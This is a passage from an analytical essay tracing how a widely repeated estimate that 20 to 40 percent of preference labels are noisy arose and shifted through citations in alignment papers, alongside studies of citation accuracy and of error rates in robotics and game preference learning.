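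Leung and colleagues believe this pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors, but the citation counts don't establish that effect. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubt that the letter by itself profoundly influenced medical care, and regard its use as typical of how drug companies and others shaped opinion. Articles that cite the letter may also have relied on other evidence. The finding about the missing qualification doesn't depend on what caused the crisis, because anyone can check it by comparing the articles with the letter.

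In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for it. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, which other works had cited 4,125 times in total. Many of those works presumably cited the articles for something else, so the total overstates the estimate's reach. Some authors had changed the number or its context, and some gave no source.

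People who correct myths can also cite claims without checking them. In a familiar story, scientists in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point and overstated the iron in spinach tenfold, and German researchers discovered the error in the 1930s. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, recounts how Ole Bjørn Rekdal tried to trace this story for his article "Academic Urban Legends" and found no study from either decade. One author, Larsson, had taken the story from another, Hamblin, and changed the details. Hamblin had given no reference, according to the Chartered College of Teaching. Both men had presented themselves as opponents of careless science. Rekdal concluded that digital tools make it easier both to expose myths and to cite sources without checking them.

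If the citations for a claim don't lead back to evidence, the people who repeated it had no documented reason to believe it, but it may still be true. According to a later reconstruction of the early spinach research, a real decimal error did occur, which could explain where Hamblin got the idea. Similarly, tracing a noise figure to an unsuitable source doesn't prove that preference labels are accurate.

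### Whether people read what they cite

Misprints offer a way to estimate how many authors consult the works they cite. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, examined about 4,300 citations of a celebrated 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. They found 196 misprints, such as wrong page numbers, but only 45 different ones, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to make the same slip in a four-digit number by chance, so the 151 repeats almost certainly came from copying other reference lists. Suppose that everyone who introduced a new misprint had read the paper and everyone who repeated one had not. The share of readers is then

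$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23,$$

where $D$ is the number of distinct misprints and $T$ is the total. Simkin and Roychowdhury also built a model in which each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper, then either consults the original or copies the reference, with a small chance of a new misprint either way. Depending on how they treated the growth in citations, this gave 22 or 17 percent, and they settled on about 20 percent.

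Simkin and Roychowdhury define a "reader" as someone who at least consulted the original or a trusted database when compiling the reference list. Someone who read the paper carefully but copied the reference from another bibliography therefore counts as a non-reader. They argue that this was rare because anyone with the original at hand had little to gain from copying. This argument is weaker now that many researchers import references with software. Simkin and Roychowdhury also acknowledge in *An introduction to the theory of citing* that citations with misprints are unrepresentative, because fewer of them come from people who read the original.

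Other counts of copied errors vary widely. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes an earlier analysis by Broadus, who found that 23 percent of the citing papers repeated an incorrect reference from a well-known book. Hoerman and Nowicke concluded that six of seven papers had copied a quotation from an intermediate source. Copying is evidently common enough to spread an error from paper to paper, but we can't tell from misprints what fraction of scientists read their sources.

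### How often the source fails to support the claim

Checking citations against their sources is a more direct test. Medical researchers call a mismatch a quotation error, even when the author only paraphrased. An error usually counts as major if the source seriously contradicts the claim or doesn't support it at all. In one example, authors stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Writing "42 patients" when the source reports 42 abscesses in 40 patients would be a minor error.

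In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 studies of quotation errors and estimated that 25.4 percent of quotations were wrong, including 11.9 percent with major errors. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9 percent were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0), including 8.0 percent with major errors.

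The error rate fell between the two analyses because the update calculated it differently, not because authors became more careful. Many of the studies reported only how many references they had checked, but an article may cite one reference several times for different statements, so dividing errors by references makes the rate too high. For the update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing number of statements. When they applied the same correction to the original 28 studies, the old figure fell by a third, from 25.4 to 17.0 percent. They found no trend in accuracy over about four decades.

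Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgment. In the seven studies that reported agreement between checkers, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.73, which is good, but the checkers still sometimes disagreed. Results also differed so much between studies that Baethge and Jergas expect a new one to find that anywhere from 5 to 46 percent of citations are incorrect. An incorrect citation doesn't make the claim false, because another source may support it.

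The checkers also found that 5.3 percent of quotations were secondary, meaning that the author cited a paper that had taken the claim from another source. Secondary quotation is how amplification begins, and many researchers count it as an error because the cited paper doesn't contain the original evidence.

Figures from other fields are similar. In ecology, Todd and colleagues found that 7.2 percent of 306 citations did not support the claim in any way, as *MyCites* reports. In psychology, 9.5 percent of 3,347 citing claims completely mischaracterised the earlier research, according to a count mentioned in *Telephone Games*, which traces how psychologists adopted a method by copying one another's citations.

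### What researchers know about machine learning

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), an early account of similar habits in machine learning, relies on examples. One concerns the paper that introduced batch normalization, a widely used technique for training neural networks. That paper attributed the technique's success to reducing "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of a network's internal activations during training, but never specified how to measure that change. Later work cast doubt on the explanation. Another paper nevertheless called the problem "well-known", an example of what Greenberg calls citation transmutation.

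Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise what the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack several meanings into one term. Their examples include "interpretability" and "bias", and "noise" in preference learning would also fit. They suspect that rapid growth, inexperienced or overworked reviewers and the rewards for striking results encourage these habits, but they call this speculation. They chose their examples, some from their own papers, to provoke discussion, and the examples don't measure how common the habits were or whether they were increasing. Early readers objected that a faster, less careful process might produce more progress overall.

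More recently, researchers have counted references to works that don't exist, which language models often produce. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted about 740,000 references and searched databases of real papers for those that named these conferences or the main preprint server. The researchers then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with at least one unmatched title. They found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28 percent) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 percent). At the latest conference, the share was 3.7 percent.

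Those figures are a lower bound, because the software covered only some of the references. But Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated even if a similar work existed, as long as at least two details, such as the authors and the page numbers, matched no reliable source. Some of these may be garbled references to real papers. The researchers warn that false entries can come from Google Scholar or reference software, so a fabricated reference doesn't prove that a language model wrote the paper.

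*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated citations in at least 53 (about 1 percent) of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports 13 fabricated citations in a set of 50 AI survey papers, 11 of them in two papers. The first version of that audit extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, including three of the four with fabrications, so counts from automatic searches can evidently miss a lot.

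None of these checks would detect a problem with the 20 to 40 percent figure, because Gao and colleagues' paper exists and a correctly formatted reference to it passes. To find the problem, someone has to open the paper, follow its table to the original studies and compare what they measured. Unlike the medical studies, these conference studies don't test whether a source supports a claim. If major citation errors were as common in language processing as in medicine, a paper with the median of 39 references, each cited once, would contain about three citations that fail to support their claims, but this is only an extrapolation.

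The effect of machine learning's publishing habits on the spread of such claims is also conjecture. Researchers post preprints before peer review, so a figure can enter other papers within weeks. But preprints are also free to read, and their authors can correct them quickly, as the revised audit of survey papers illustrates. Short related-work sections probably do more harm. An author who has half a sentence for several earlier papers can easily drop a qualification such as "with ties counted as disagreement". Baethge and Jergas advise authors to read the papers they cite and not to rely on abstracts. The range of 20 to 40 percent appears in an abstract without its table.

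A striking number in an introduction may get less scrutiny than one in the results, because the experiments can succeed even if the introduction's number is wrong. Authors who propose a method for noisy labels also have a reason to prefer a high noise rate. Greenberg found a comparable situation among 17 papers on animal and cell models of the muscle disease, which needed the β amyloid claim to justify their experiments. Of their 32 citations to data on the claim, 31 were to papers that supported it.

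Such claims are easier to check in machine learning than in medicine. Testing the β amyloid claim would have required muscle biopsies, whereas anyone can download a dataset such as MultiPref and calculate how often its annotators agree.

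## How did the 20 to 40 percent figure change as it was cited?

In April 2024, Gao and colleagues wrote that 20 to 40 percent of the preference pairs used in alignment "are noisy". Two and a half years later, *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) stated that 20 to 40 percent of annotations in common datasets "contain labeling errors". The second statement is much stronger, but no new measurement explains the difference. The wording changed in small steps, mostly in introductions and literature reviews, as authors picked a different verb, shortened a definition or added a reference.

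### One table becomes seven studies

The earliest repetition found so far is in *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, May 2024), which proposes a training method that filters out suspect labels. To motivate the method, *ROPO* states that many studies have "observed" noise levels of 20 to 40 percent in preference data, whether humans or language models supplied the labels. It cites Gao and colleagues' paper first, followed by the six works in that paper's table of noise rates, which are the publications on MT-Bench, RLAIF, Llama 2, UltraFeedback, SLiC-HF and Nash learning.

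The seven works cited are one compilation and the six papers it compiled, but to a reader they look like seven studies that independently found the same thing. The word "observed" also obscures the fact that Gao and colleagues derived the noise rates by subtraction, using agreement and accuracy figures. The effect resembles Greenberg's amplification, except that the six compiled papers do have data on a related question.

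An earlier version of ROPO, from April 2024, predates Gao and colleagues' paper, so Liang and colleagues must have added that reference when they revised the text. They probably added the other six at the same time, since those match the table so exactly.

The range also changes within ROPO. When Liang and colleagues tried discarding 10, 20 or 30 percent of the training pairs, 20 and 30 percent worked better than 10. Their explanation is that the noise ratio in preference data is generally "between 20%-30%", for which they cite only Gao and colleagues. This may be a slip, because Gao and colleagues give 20 to 30 points as the loss in win rate when noise is very high. The explanation is doubtful for other reasons too. The test used UltraFeedback Binarized, whose labels come from GPT-4's scores, and Gao and colleagues' table has no noise rate for those labels. In part of the test, Liang and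 colleagues had also flipped 20 or 40 percent of the labels themselves. They still recommend discarding 20 percent in practice, so they are using the borrowed figure to help justify a setting of the algorithm.

### A softer verb and a reference that leads nowhere

Some papers repeat the claim without strengthening it. In *Robust Preference Optimization*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) stay close to the wording of the original abstract but write that 20 to 40 percent of pairs "can be noisy". They also define noise more broadly, to include legitimate disagreement about subjective topics, which they say is functionally the same as noise for an algorithm that tries to learn a single shared preference. Disagreement rates are at least relevant evidence for noise in that sense, so this definition suits the source better than the one in Gao and colleagues' own paper, where a noisy preference contradicts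 the truth.

Besides Gao and colleagues, Cao and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues for the figure. That paper is a theoretical work on training classifiers with randomly flipped labels. It appeared four years before Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons, so it can't contain a noise rate for the preference datasets of language models. In Greenberg's terms, this is a dead-end citation. Elsewhere in their paper, Cao and colleagues appropriately cite Natarajan and colleagues for the general problem of learning from noisy labels, and they may have carried the reference over from there.

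Their literature review contains a similar slip. It says ORPO alternates between training with a robust loss and filtering out a fixed fraction of high-loss examples, but that description fits ROPO, a different method by other researchers.

Cao and colleagues' work later became *RE-PO*, presented at ICLR 2026. Neither its abstract nor the earlier one gives a noise rate. The 20 to 40 percent range was in the earlier version's introduction, so its absence from the new abstract doesn't indicate a correction. The new abstract does describe the problem differently. The old one began by observing that human preferences are pluralistic and that annotators can make mistakes. The new one refers to "substantial label noise" and attributes it to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and careless or hostile feedback, without listing legitimate disagreement.

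### From noise to labeling errors

The strongest wording is in an appendix to PORT, a method that weights individual words or word fragments when training on noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues write that "empirical studies" suggest the range of 20 to 40 percent, but they cite only ROPO, which contains no study of how often annotators make mistakes. The ROPO preprint counts "incorrect or ambiguous preferences" as noise, whereas the PORT appendix omits the ambiguous ones and treats every noisy label as an error.

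PORT's introduction lists annotator disagreement, pairs that are intrinsically hard to tell apart, and labeling errors as separate sources of noise, but its appendix attributes the whole 20 to 40 percent range to labeling errors. This is probably loose writing more than a considered claim, but a reader looking for an annotator error rate could take the range to be one.

Zhu and colleagues may not have worked closely from the paper they cite. They group ROPO with label smoothing, a technique that treats each label as slightly uncertain, and say that ROPO adjusts its correction to an estimated noise level. In the ROPO preprint, however, Liang and colleagues criticise label smoothing, and their method discards a share of the data, with the size of that share set by the user in advance. PORT cites the 2025 ICML version of ROPO, which may differ from the preprint.

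To see the evidence for PORT's sentence, a reader has to follow the citations from PORT to ROPO, then to Gao and colleagues, and then from their table to the original studies. In one of those studies, graduate students sometimes disagreed about which chatbot had written the better travel blog post.

### Other papers with a figure for noise

Eleven semantic searches of a full-text collection of preprints on 6 December 2026 found further examples. These searches match the meaning of a passage rather than its exact words. They did not use a citation index, which would have listed papers that cite Gao and colleagues regardless of what those papers say.

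Two of the papers concern the supervision of human annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) puts preference noise at "rates exceeding 20% in many datasets", citing Zhao, Munos, Cui, Touvron and their respective colleagues. These are the four sources for the reward-model entries in Gao and colleagues' table, listed in the same order. Those entries show how often a reward model failed to predict a label, but readers of a paper about monitoring annotators will naturally take them for the annotators' own error rates. This is close to what Greenberg calls citation diversion. The sentence before the 20% claim in the paper is accurate, however, as it cites Gao and colleagues, among others, for the finding that noisy labels can harm alignment, which their experiments support.

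*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) has almost the same sentence, with noise "often exceeding 20% in real datasets" and the same four references in the same order. The two papers also share other nearly identical passages, so counting them as independent repetitions would be a mistake.

A similar figure has a different origin. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) write that recent works have raised the concern that labels in popular datasets such as HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, contain "more than 25% of noise". They cite two works, neither of them Gao and colleagues' paper. They report the figure as a concern, which is a weaker claim than PORT's. But they then define mislabeled data as a clean dataset in which each label flips with a fixed probability, so a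 reader may easily take 25 percent as a value for that probability.

The same percentage appears in *RLTHF* (2025) as the share of human labels that were reversed. *RLTHF* trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label that the model contradicted, which was 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. It then used the altered labels as the ground truth for its experiments. To check the procedure, it trained models with DPO on the original and the altered labels, and concluded that the reversals had corrected more labels than they had spoiled. This is some evidence for a net benefit, but labels that follow one model's scores are also more consistent and therefore easier to learn from, so the test can't establish that a quarter of the original labels were wrong.

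Some researchers avoid borrowing a number. Pan and colleagues ran the error detector Cleanlab on two human-labeled datasets, and it flagged 38.97 percent of HH-RLHF and 3.58 percent of HelpSteer. If flagged shares are any guide, no single range describes preference data in general. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which compares methods for cleaning preference data, states that such data has no ground truth for correctness. It evaluates each method by how well a model trained on the cleaned data performs. It also reports that removing suspect labels worked better than flipping them, as one might expect if many of those labels were ambiguous rather than reversed.

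| Paper | What it says about noise | Source it gives | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 20–40% of pairs "are noisy" | Six earlier works | Agreement and accuracy became noise (diversion) |
| Liang and colleagues | Many studies "observed" 20–40% | Gao and colleagues and the same six works | One compilation looks like seven findings (amplification) |
| *How Humans Help LLMs* | Above 20% "in many datasets" | Four of the six works | Reward-model errors look like annotator noise (diversion) |
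| *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* | "often exceeding 20%" | The same four works | As above |
| Cao and colleagues | 20–40% "can be noisy" | Gao and colleagues; Natarajan and colleagues | Softer wording, one dead-end citation |
| Im and Li | Concern about "more than 25%" in HH-RLHF | Two other works | A separate figure, reported as a concern |
| *RLTHF* | 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR labels reversed | Its own reward model | Model mismatch treated as error |
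| Zhu and colleagues | 20–40% "contain labeling errors" | ROPO only | Secondary citation; noise became error |
| Pan and colleagues | 3.58% for HelpSteer, 38.97% for HH-RLHF | Their own run of Cleanlab | No borrowed figure; flagged share called a noise ratio |
| *Clean First, Align Later* | No ground truth exists | None needed | No distortion |

These ten papers are only part of the citation network, whereas Greenberg worked from 242 papers and could count where their citations went. Searches for statements about noise rates favour papers that repeat such a figure, and can miss papers that cite Gao and colleagues only for their experiment or that dispute the range. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often citations distort the figure or to tell whether the figure influenced anyone's choice of method. It also doesn't prove who copied from whom, although matching lists of references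 are good evidence of a common source. The mismatches are easier to establish, because anyone can compare a sentence with the work it cites.

### Does 10 points more noise cost 30 points of performance?

Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment, and one of its results often appears alongside the 20 to 40 percent range. They report in their abstract that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points can lower the win rate by 30 points.

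They used T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on two tasks, summarization with TL;DR and helpful dialogue with Anthropic's dataset. For each task they trained a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters on the existing preference labels. After ordinary fine-tuning, T5-Large generated eight responses to each prompt, and these were grouped at random into four pairs. A simulated annotator labeled the pairs according to the gold model's scores, except for a controlled share of mistakes between 5 and 50 percent. They then trained T5-Large on these labels with DPO. The win rate is the share of held-out prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

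The simulated annotator made mistakes in one of three ways:

- With random noise, it reversed the correct label with a fixed probability.
- With stochastic noise, it preferred the better response with probability $\sigma\big((s_w - s_l)/\gamma\big)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the gold scores of the better and the worse response. A larger $\gamma$ makes it less predictable.
- With Gaussian noise, it added a random error to each score before comparing them, much as an inaccurate reward model might.

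A noise rate in the lower half of the 20 to 40 percent range can arise without any labeling errors. The formula for stochastic noise is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model when $\gamma = 1$. On TL;DR, Gao and colleagues needed a $\gamma$ of 0.9 for a noise rate of 20 percent and 1.25 for 25 percent. On the dialogue data, they needed 0.75 for 25 percent and 1.06 for 30 percent. An annotator who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly would therefore have produced a noise rate between 20 and 30 percent on both tasks, provided that the gold scores are on the scale that the model assumes.

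Gao and colleagues found that the damage from added noise depends heavily on how much noise there already is. Below a noise rate of 30 percent, 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points only between 40 percent and 50 percent, the highest rate tested, where labels go from slightly better than random to random. The trained model still beat its starting point on more than half of the prompts at 45 percent noise, but not at 50 percent.

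A rough calculation shows why the decline should steepen. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by a fraction $1-2\varepsilon$ of the total. If a learner simply averages over many labels, $N$ noisy labels are worth about

$$N_{\text{clean}} \approx N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

clean ones. A dataset with 20 percent random flips is then worth 36 percent of its size in clean labels. The value is 16 percent at a flip rate of 30 percent, 4 percent at 40, and zero at 50. Neural networks don't average labels this neatly, but a large dataset can evidently lose most of its information and still point in the right direction, until no information remains.

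Gao and colleagues' abstract and the papers that repeat its claim leave out the condition that the noise must already exceed 40 percent. Cao and colleagues keep the units and write that a "mere" 10-point increase in noise can lower performance by 30 points. Liang and colleagues change percentage points to percent, writing that a "10% increase" in the noise rate may bring a "30% decrease" in performance. Taken literally, a 10 percent increase could mean going from 40 to 44 percent noise, a rise of 4 percentage points rather than the 10 that Gao and colleagues describe.

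Both papers make this claim close to where they cite the range of 20 to 40 percent. Together, the two figures suggest that ordinary preference data is almost noisy enough to cause a collapse. The experiment gives little reason to think so, because the steep losses begin at 40 percent, the top of the range.

### What other experiments found

The claim can be roughly checked against experiments in which other researchers flipped labels at random and trained models with DPO. Liang and colleagues ran such experiments with two language models on three datasets. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports averages over ten runs on Anthropic's dialogues and on UltraFeedback Binarized, and Zhu and colleagues tested three flip rates on the same dialogues. The table gives DPO's win rate in percent at each share of added flips. The opponents and judges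 differ between papers, so only the changes along a row are comparable.

| Experiment | No flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |
| Liang and colleagues, TL;DR, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Liang and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Anthropic dialogues | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
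| *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, UltraFeedback | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Anthropic dialogues, Llama-2-7B | – | 59.3 | 53.4 |

The largest drop in win rate with 20 percent of labels flipped is 14.4 points, in the first row. Across Liang and colleagues' six combinations of model and dataset, the drops ranged from 1.5 points to that 14.4. If every 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by 30 points, flipping 20 percent of labels would have lowered it by 60. The win rate fell most for summarisation, perhaps because, as Liang and colleagues suggest, it is a more objective task than dialogue. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) instead measures the share of pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, which fell from 63.6 to 55.2 percent as flips rose to 40 percent. That decline was gradual, but it covered more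 than half of the distance to chance.

The choice of measure matters for reward models as well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that the accuracy of reward models trained on several datasets held up fairly well when 30 percent of the labels were flipped. The models became less confident, with predicted probabilities clustering around one half. For UltraFeedback, this made the probabilities more realistic, lowering a standard measure of miscalibration from 0.183 to 0.086. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measures the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Halving this gap took random swaps of about 16 percent of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters and about 33 percent for one with 2 billion. Accuracy did not decline in step with the gap, so an author can make noise look more or less harmful by choosing which of the two to cite.

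Gao and colleagues also concluded that the three types of noise do similar harm at the same rate. But in all three, the simulated annotator is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, as long as the noise rate is below 50 percent. Real annotators may share a bias that makes the wrong label more likely on some pairs, and the damage can then depend on more than the noise rate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates this kind of bias by concentrating the flips along a feature unrelated to the true preference. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, none of the methods it compares recovered the true preference. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), when the flips favoured shorter responses, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20 percent and above.

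The gentle declines in the table might seem to settle the matter against the 30-point claim, but they come with a complication. Gao and colleagues started from labels that were correct by construction. The other researchers added flips to datasets that already contained some unknown share of wrong labels, and a flip corrects a label that was wrong before. If a share $\varepsilon$ was wrong at the start and a share $a$ is then flipped at random, the new total is

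$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon + a(1-2\varepsilon).$$

Suppose that 30 percent of the original labels were wrong, the middle of the 20 to 40 percent range. Flipping 40 percent of all the labels would raise the error rate by only 16 points, to 46 percent. The decline of 21.6 points in the first row would then be fairly steep. On Anthropic's dialogues, which Gao and colleagues also used in part, the same flips would have raised the error rate well into the range where they saw the heaviest losses, yet DPO lost about 5 points. Differences in models, opponents and judges may account for some of this. Still, it's hard to believe both that 30 percent of those labels were already wrong at random and that a few more points of noise at that level cause severe losses.

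## Where do the smaller figures, from 5 to 20 percent, come from?

Preference-learning algorithms often include a much smaller error rate, usually 10 percent. An early source is the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, who had people watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and choose the clip in which a simulated robot or an Atari player did better. They assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which implied that about 5 percent of labels were wrong even on easy pairs.

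### One random answer in ten

In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap between the two scores grows. At a gap of 10, the model predicts that annotators choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. But the contractors spent only three to five seconds on an average pair and could answer with the arrow keys, so a contractor might press the wrong key even when one robot was running and the other had fallen over.

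Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people have a constant chance of error, which doesn't shrink to zero when one option is far better. They therefore "assume there is a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random". If $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the annotator chooses clip A, the probability with random answers included is

$$P_e = 0.9P + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.9P + 0.05.$$

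Half of the random answers are right by chance, so when clip A is plainly better and $P$ is close to 1, the annotator picks the wrong clip 5 percent of the time, not 10. The formula is the same for an annotator who never answers at random but whose label flips 5 percent of the time, since $0.95P + 0.05(1-P)$ also equals $0.9P + 0.05$. A flip rate of 10 percent would give $0.8P + 0.1$, which corresponds to a random answer one time in five.

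The difference between 5 and 10 percent matters in practice. By the rough calculation used earlier for random flips, a dataset with 5 percent of its labels flipped is as informative as a clean dataset 81 percent of its size. With 10 percent flipped, it is as informative as a clean dataset 64 percent of its size.

Christiano and colleagues did not measure how often their contractors made mistakes. They list the 10 percent assumption among several changes that had helped in early experiments, and say they analyse these changes later in the paper. But none of the six variants they test removes that assumption, so their results don't show whether 2 or 20 percent would have worked as well.

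They did compare human labels with those of the artificial annotator that always chose the higher-scoring clip. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, they did about as well as the same number of artificial labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer. If random flips caused the whole shortfall, the rough formula gives

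$$(1-2\varepsilon)^2 = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx 0.11,$$

and labels that were half as efficient would have a flip rate of about 15 percent.

However, these estimates are unreliable as error rates. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that contractors were inconsistent with one another and worked at an uneven pace. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run. On one task, a simulated robot called Ant, human labels worked better than the artificial ones, so the same calculation would give the labelers a negative error rate. Those labelers had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a more useful signal than the programmed score.

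### An early measurement

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported actual mistake rates of between 5 and 10 percent in its experiments with human annotators. The paper also kept the assumption that 10 percent of answers are random and wrote out the formula, $0.9P + 0.05$, which was meant to stop the reward model from overfitting to labels that might be wrong.

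The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. They compared clips of about 1.7 seconds from nine Atari games. They could declare a tie or say they couldn't compare the clips, which probably kept the error rate down because they didn't have to guess when unsure.

Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they identified mistakes. Comparing labels with the game's score, the obvious standard, would count many deliberate choices as errors, because the contractors sometimes had other priorities. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotator penalised dying, which doesn't lower the score. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Ibarz and colleagues may have tried to exclude such choices, since they treat mislabeling and a difference in goals as separate problems.

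Researchers added mistakes to artificial labels at several rates to measure how much damage they do. At 5 to 10 percent, the effect was minor in most games but severe in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare and few pairs of clips carry any information.

This measurement is the best support for the smaller figures in the early work. The measured range runs from 5 percent, the flip rate that the formula implies, to 10 percent, the rate that a hasty reader might take from the formula. But the measurement comes from people watching very short clips of simple games, so it provides little evidence about people comparing two long answers to a medical question.

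### How random answers became flips

Four years after Christiano and colleagues' paper, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used the figure of 10 percent for a different purpose. (This is not the group that tested PaLM 2.) The paper introduced a benchmark for algorithms that train simulated robots from preferences. Testing every algorithm with real people would take too long, so the benchmark uses simulated teachers that have access to the true reward and depart from it in set ways. One chooses probabilistically, following the Bradley-Terry model. Another gives more weight to the end of each clip. Others declare a tie when the rewards are close, or skip a pair when neither clip shows the desired behaviour.

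The "Mistake" teacher always identifies the better clip and then reverses the label with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On pairs with a clear winner, it is therefore wrong twice as often as the annotator Christiano and colleagues assumed. Where Lee and colleagues define this teacher, they say only that people can make accidental errors, and give no measurement or reference for the rate. They may have taken the number from Christiano and colleagues, whom they cite for other parts of the benchmark, but 10 percent is also a natural round number to choose.

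Christiano and colleagues built the 10 percent into the learner, so that their reward model would expect some wrong labels. Lee and colleagues instead applied the number to the teacher, which put the errors into the data. Their reward model used the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula and had no information about the kind or amount of error. The two algorithms they tested often did poorly with the "Mistake" and probabilistic teachers. This result shows what happens when a learner makes no allowance for constant errors, which Christiano and colleagues had warned against.

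Later papers cite the result in stronger terms. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write that corrupting "a mere 10%" of labels can dramatically degrade performance. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites both papers for the claim that even 10 percent label error can significantly degrade performance.

In Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, the damage seemed to depend on the task and to grow steeply with the error rate. With perfect labels, the standard algorithm PEBBLE scored 877 on a walking task and pressed a button in every trial. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, it scored 749 and pressed the button in 93 percent of trials. With 30 percent flipped, it scored 431 and pressed the button in 22 percent of trials, even though it had twice as many labels as at 10 percent. The tests with perfect labels may have used different numbers of labels from those at 10 percent,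 so the comparison between them is approximate.

Robotics papers that adopt the benchmark's settings generally describe the errors as flipped labels. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses flip rates of 10 and 15 percent, and Cheng and colleagues use 10 to 30 percent. *Residual Reward Models* also gives the original reason for modelling such errors, which is that a probabilistic teacher errs mainly on close comparisons, while a mistaken one corrupts easy and hard comparisons alike. But these papers don't explain that 10 percent in 2017 and 10 percent in 2021 mean different amounts of noise.

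*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) moves the simulated teachers further from their original use by applying the flips to binary feedback, in which a teacher marks one behaviour as positive or negative instead of comparing two. Even if somebody had measured the flip rate for comparisons, it might not hold for this task.

In *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), the flip rate is only one part of the total error. Each simulated user has a flip rate between 0 and 20 percent, and users also vary in how unpredictable and short-sighted they are. Together, these settings made most users wrong 15 to 40 percent of the time. A reader could therefore cite the same simulation as having either 0 to 20 percent noise or 15 to 40 percent.

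At least one paper on language models still uses the older form. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that an annotator either judges a pair carefully or tosses a coin. If the annotator is careful 90 percent of the time, the paper's formula is the one Christiano and colleagues used.

### What happens when people contradict the reward

In robotics and games, researchers can compare human labels with a programmed reward, which language tasks usually lack. *Crowd-PrefRL* uses settings chosen to match human error rates of 12 to 37 percent, which it attributes to a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues. The highest figures are in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which examined two sets of human labels for a task from the Adroit collection in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen.

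| Source | Task | Standard of truth | Labels that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games | Not stated | 5–10% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Robot backflips | Reward function written by experts | Nearly 40% |
| Yang and colleagues | Turning a pen, "cloned" dataset | The task's programmed reward | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | Turning a pen, "human" dataset | The task's programmed reward | 60% |

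Yang and colleagues call the pen labels exceptionally noisy and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance on this task. Carelessness alone can't explain these figures, because people who ignored the clips and labeled at random would contradict the reward only about half the time. Chance could account for part of the excess if the datasets are small, but Yang and colleagues give no count of labels alongside the percentages. If the datasets aren't small, something must have made the labels contradict the reward more often than random labeling would.

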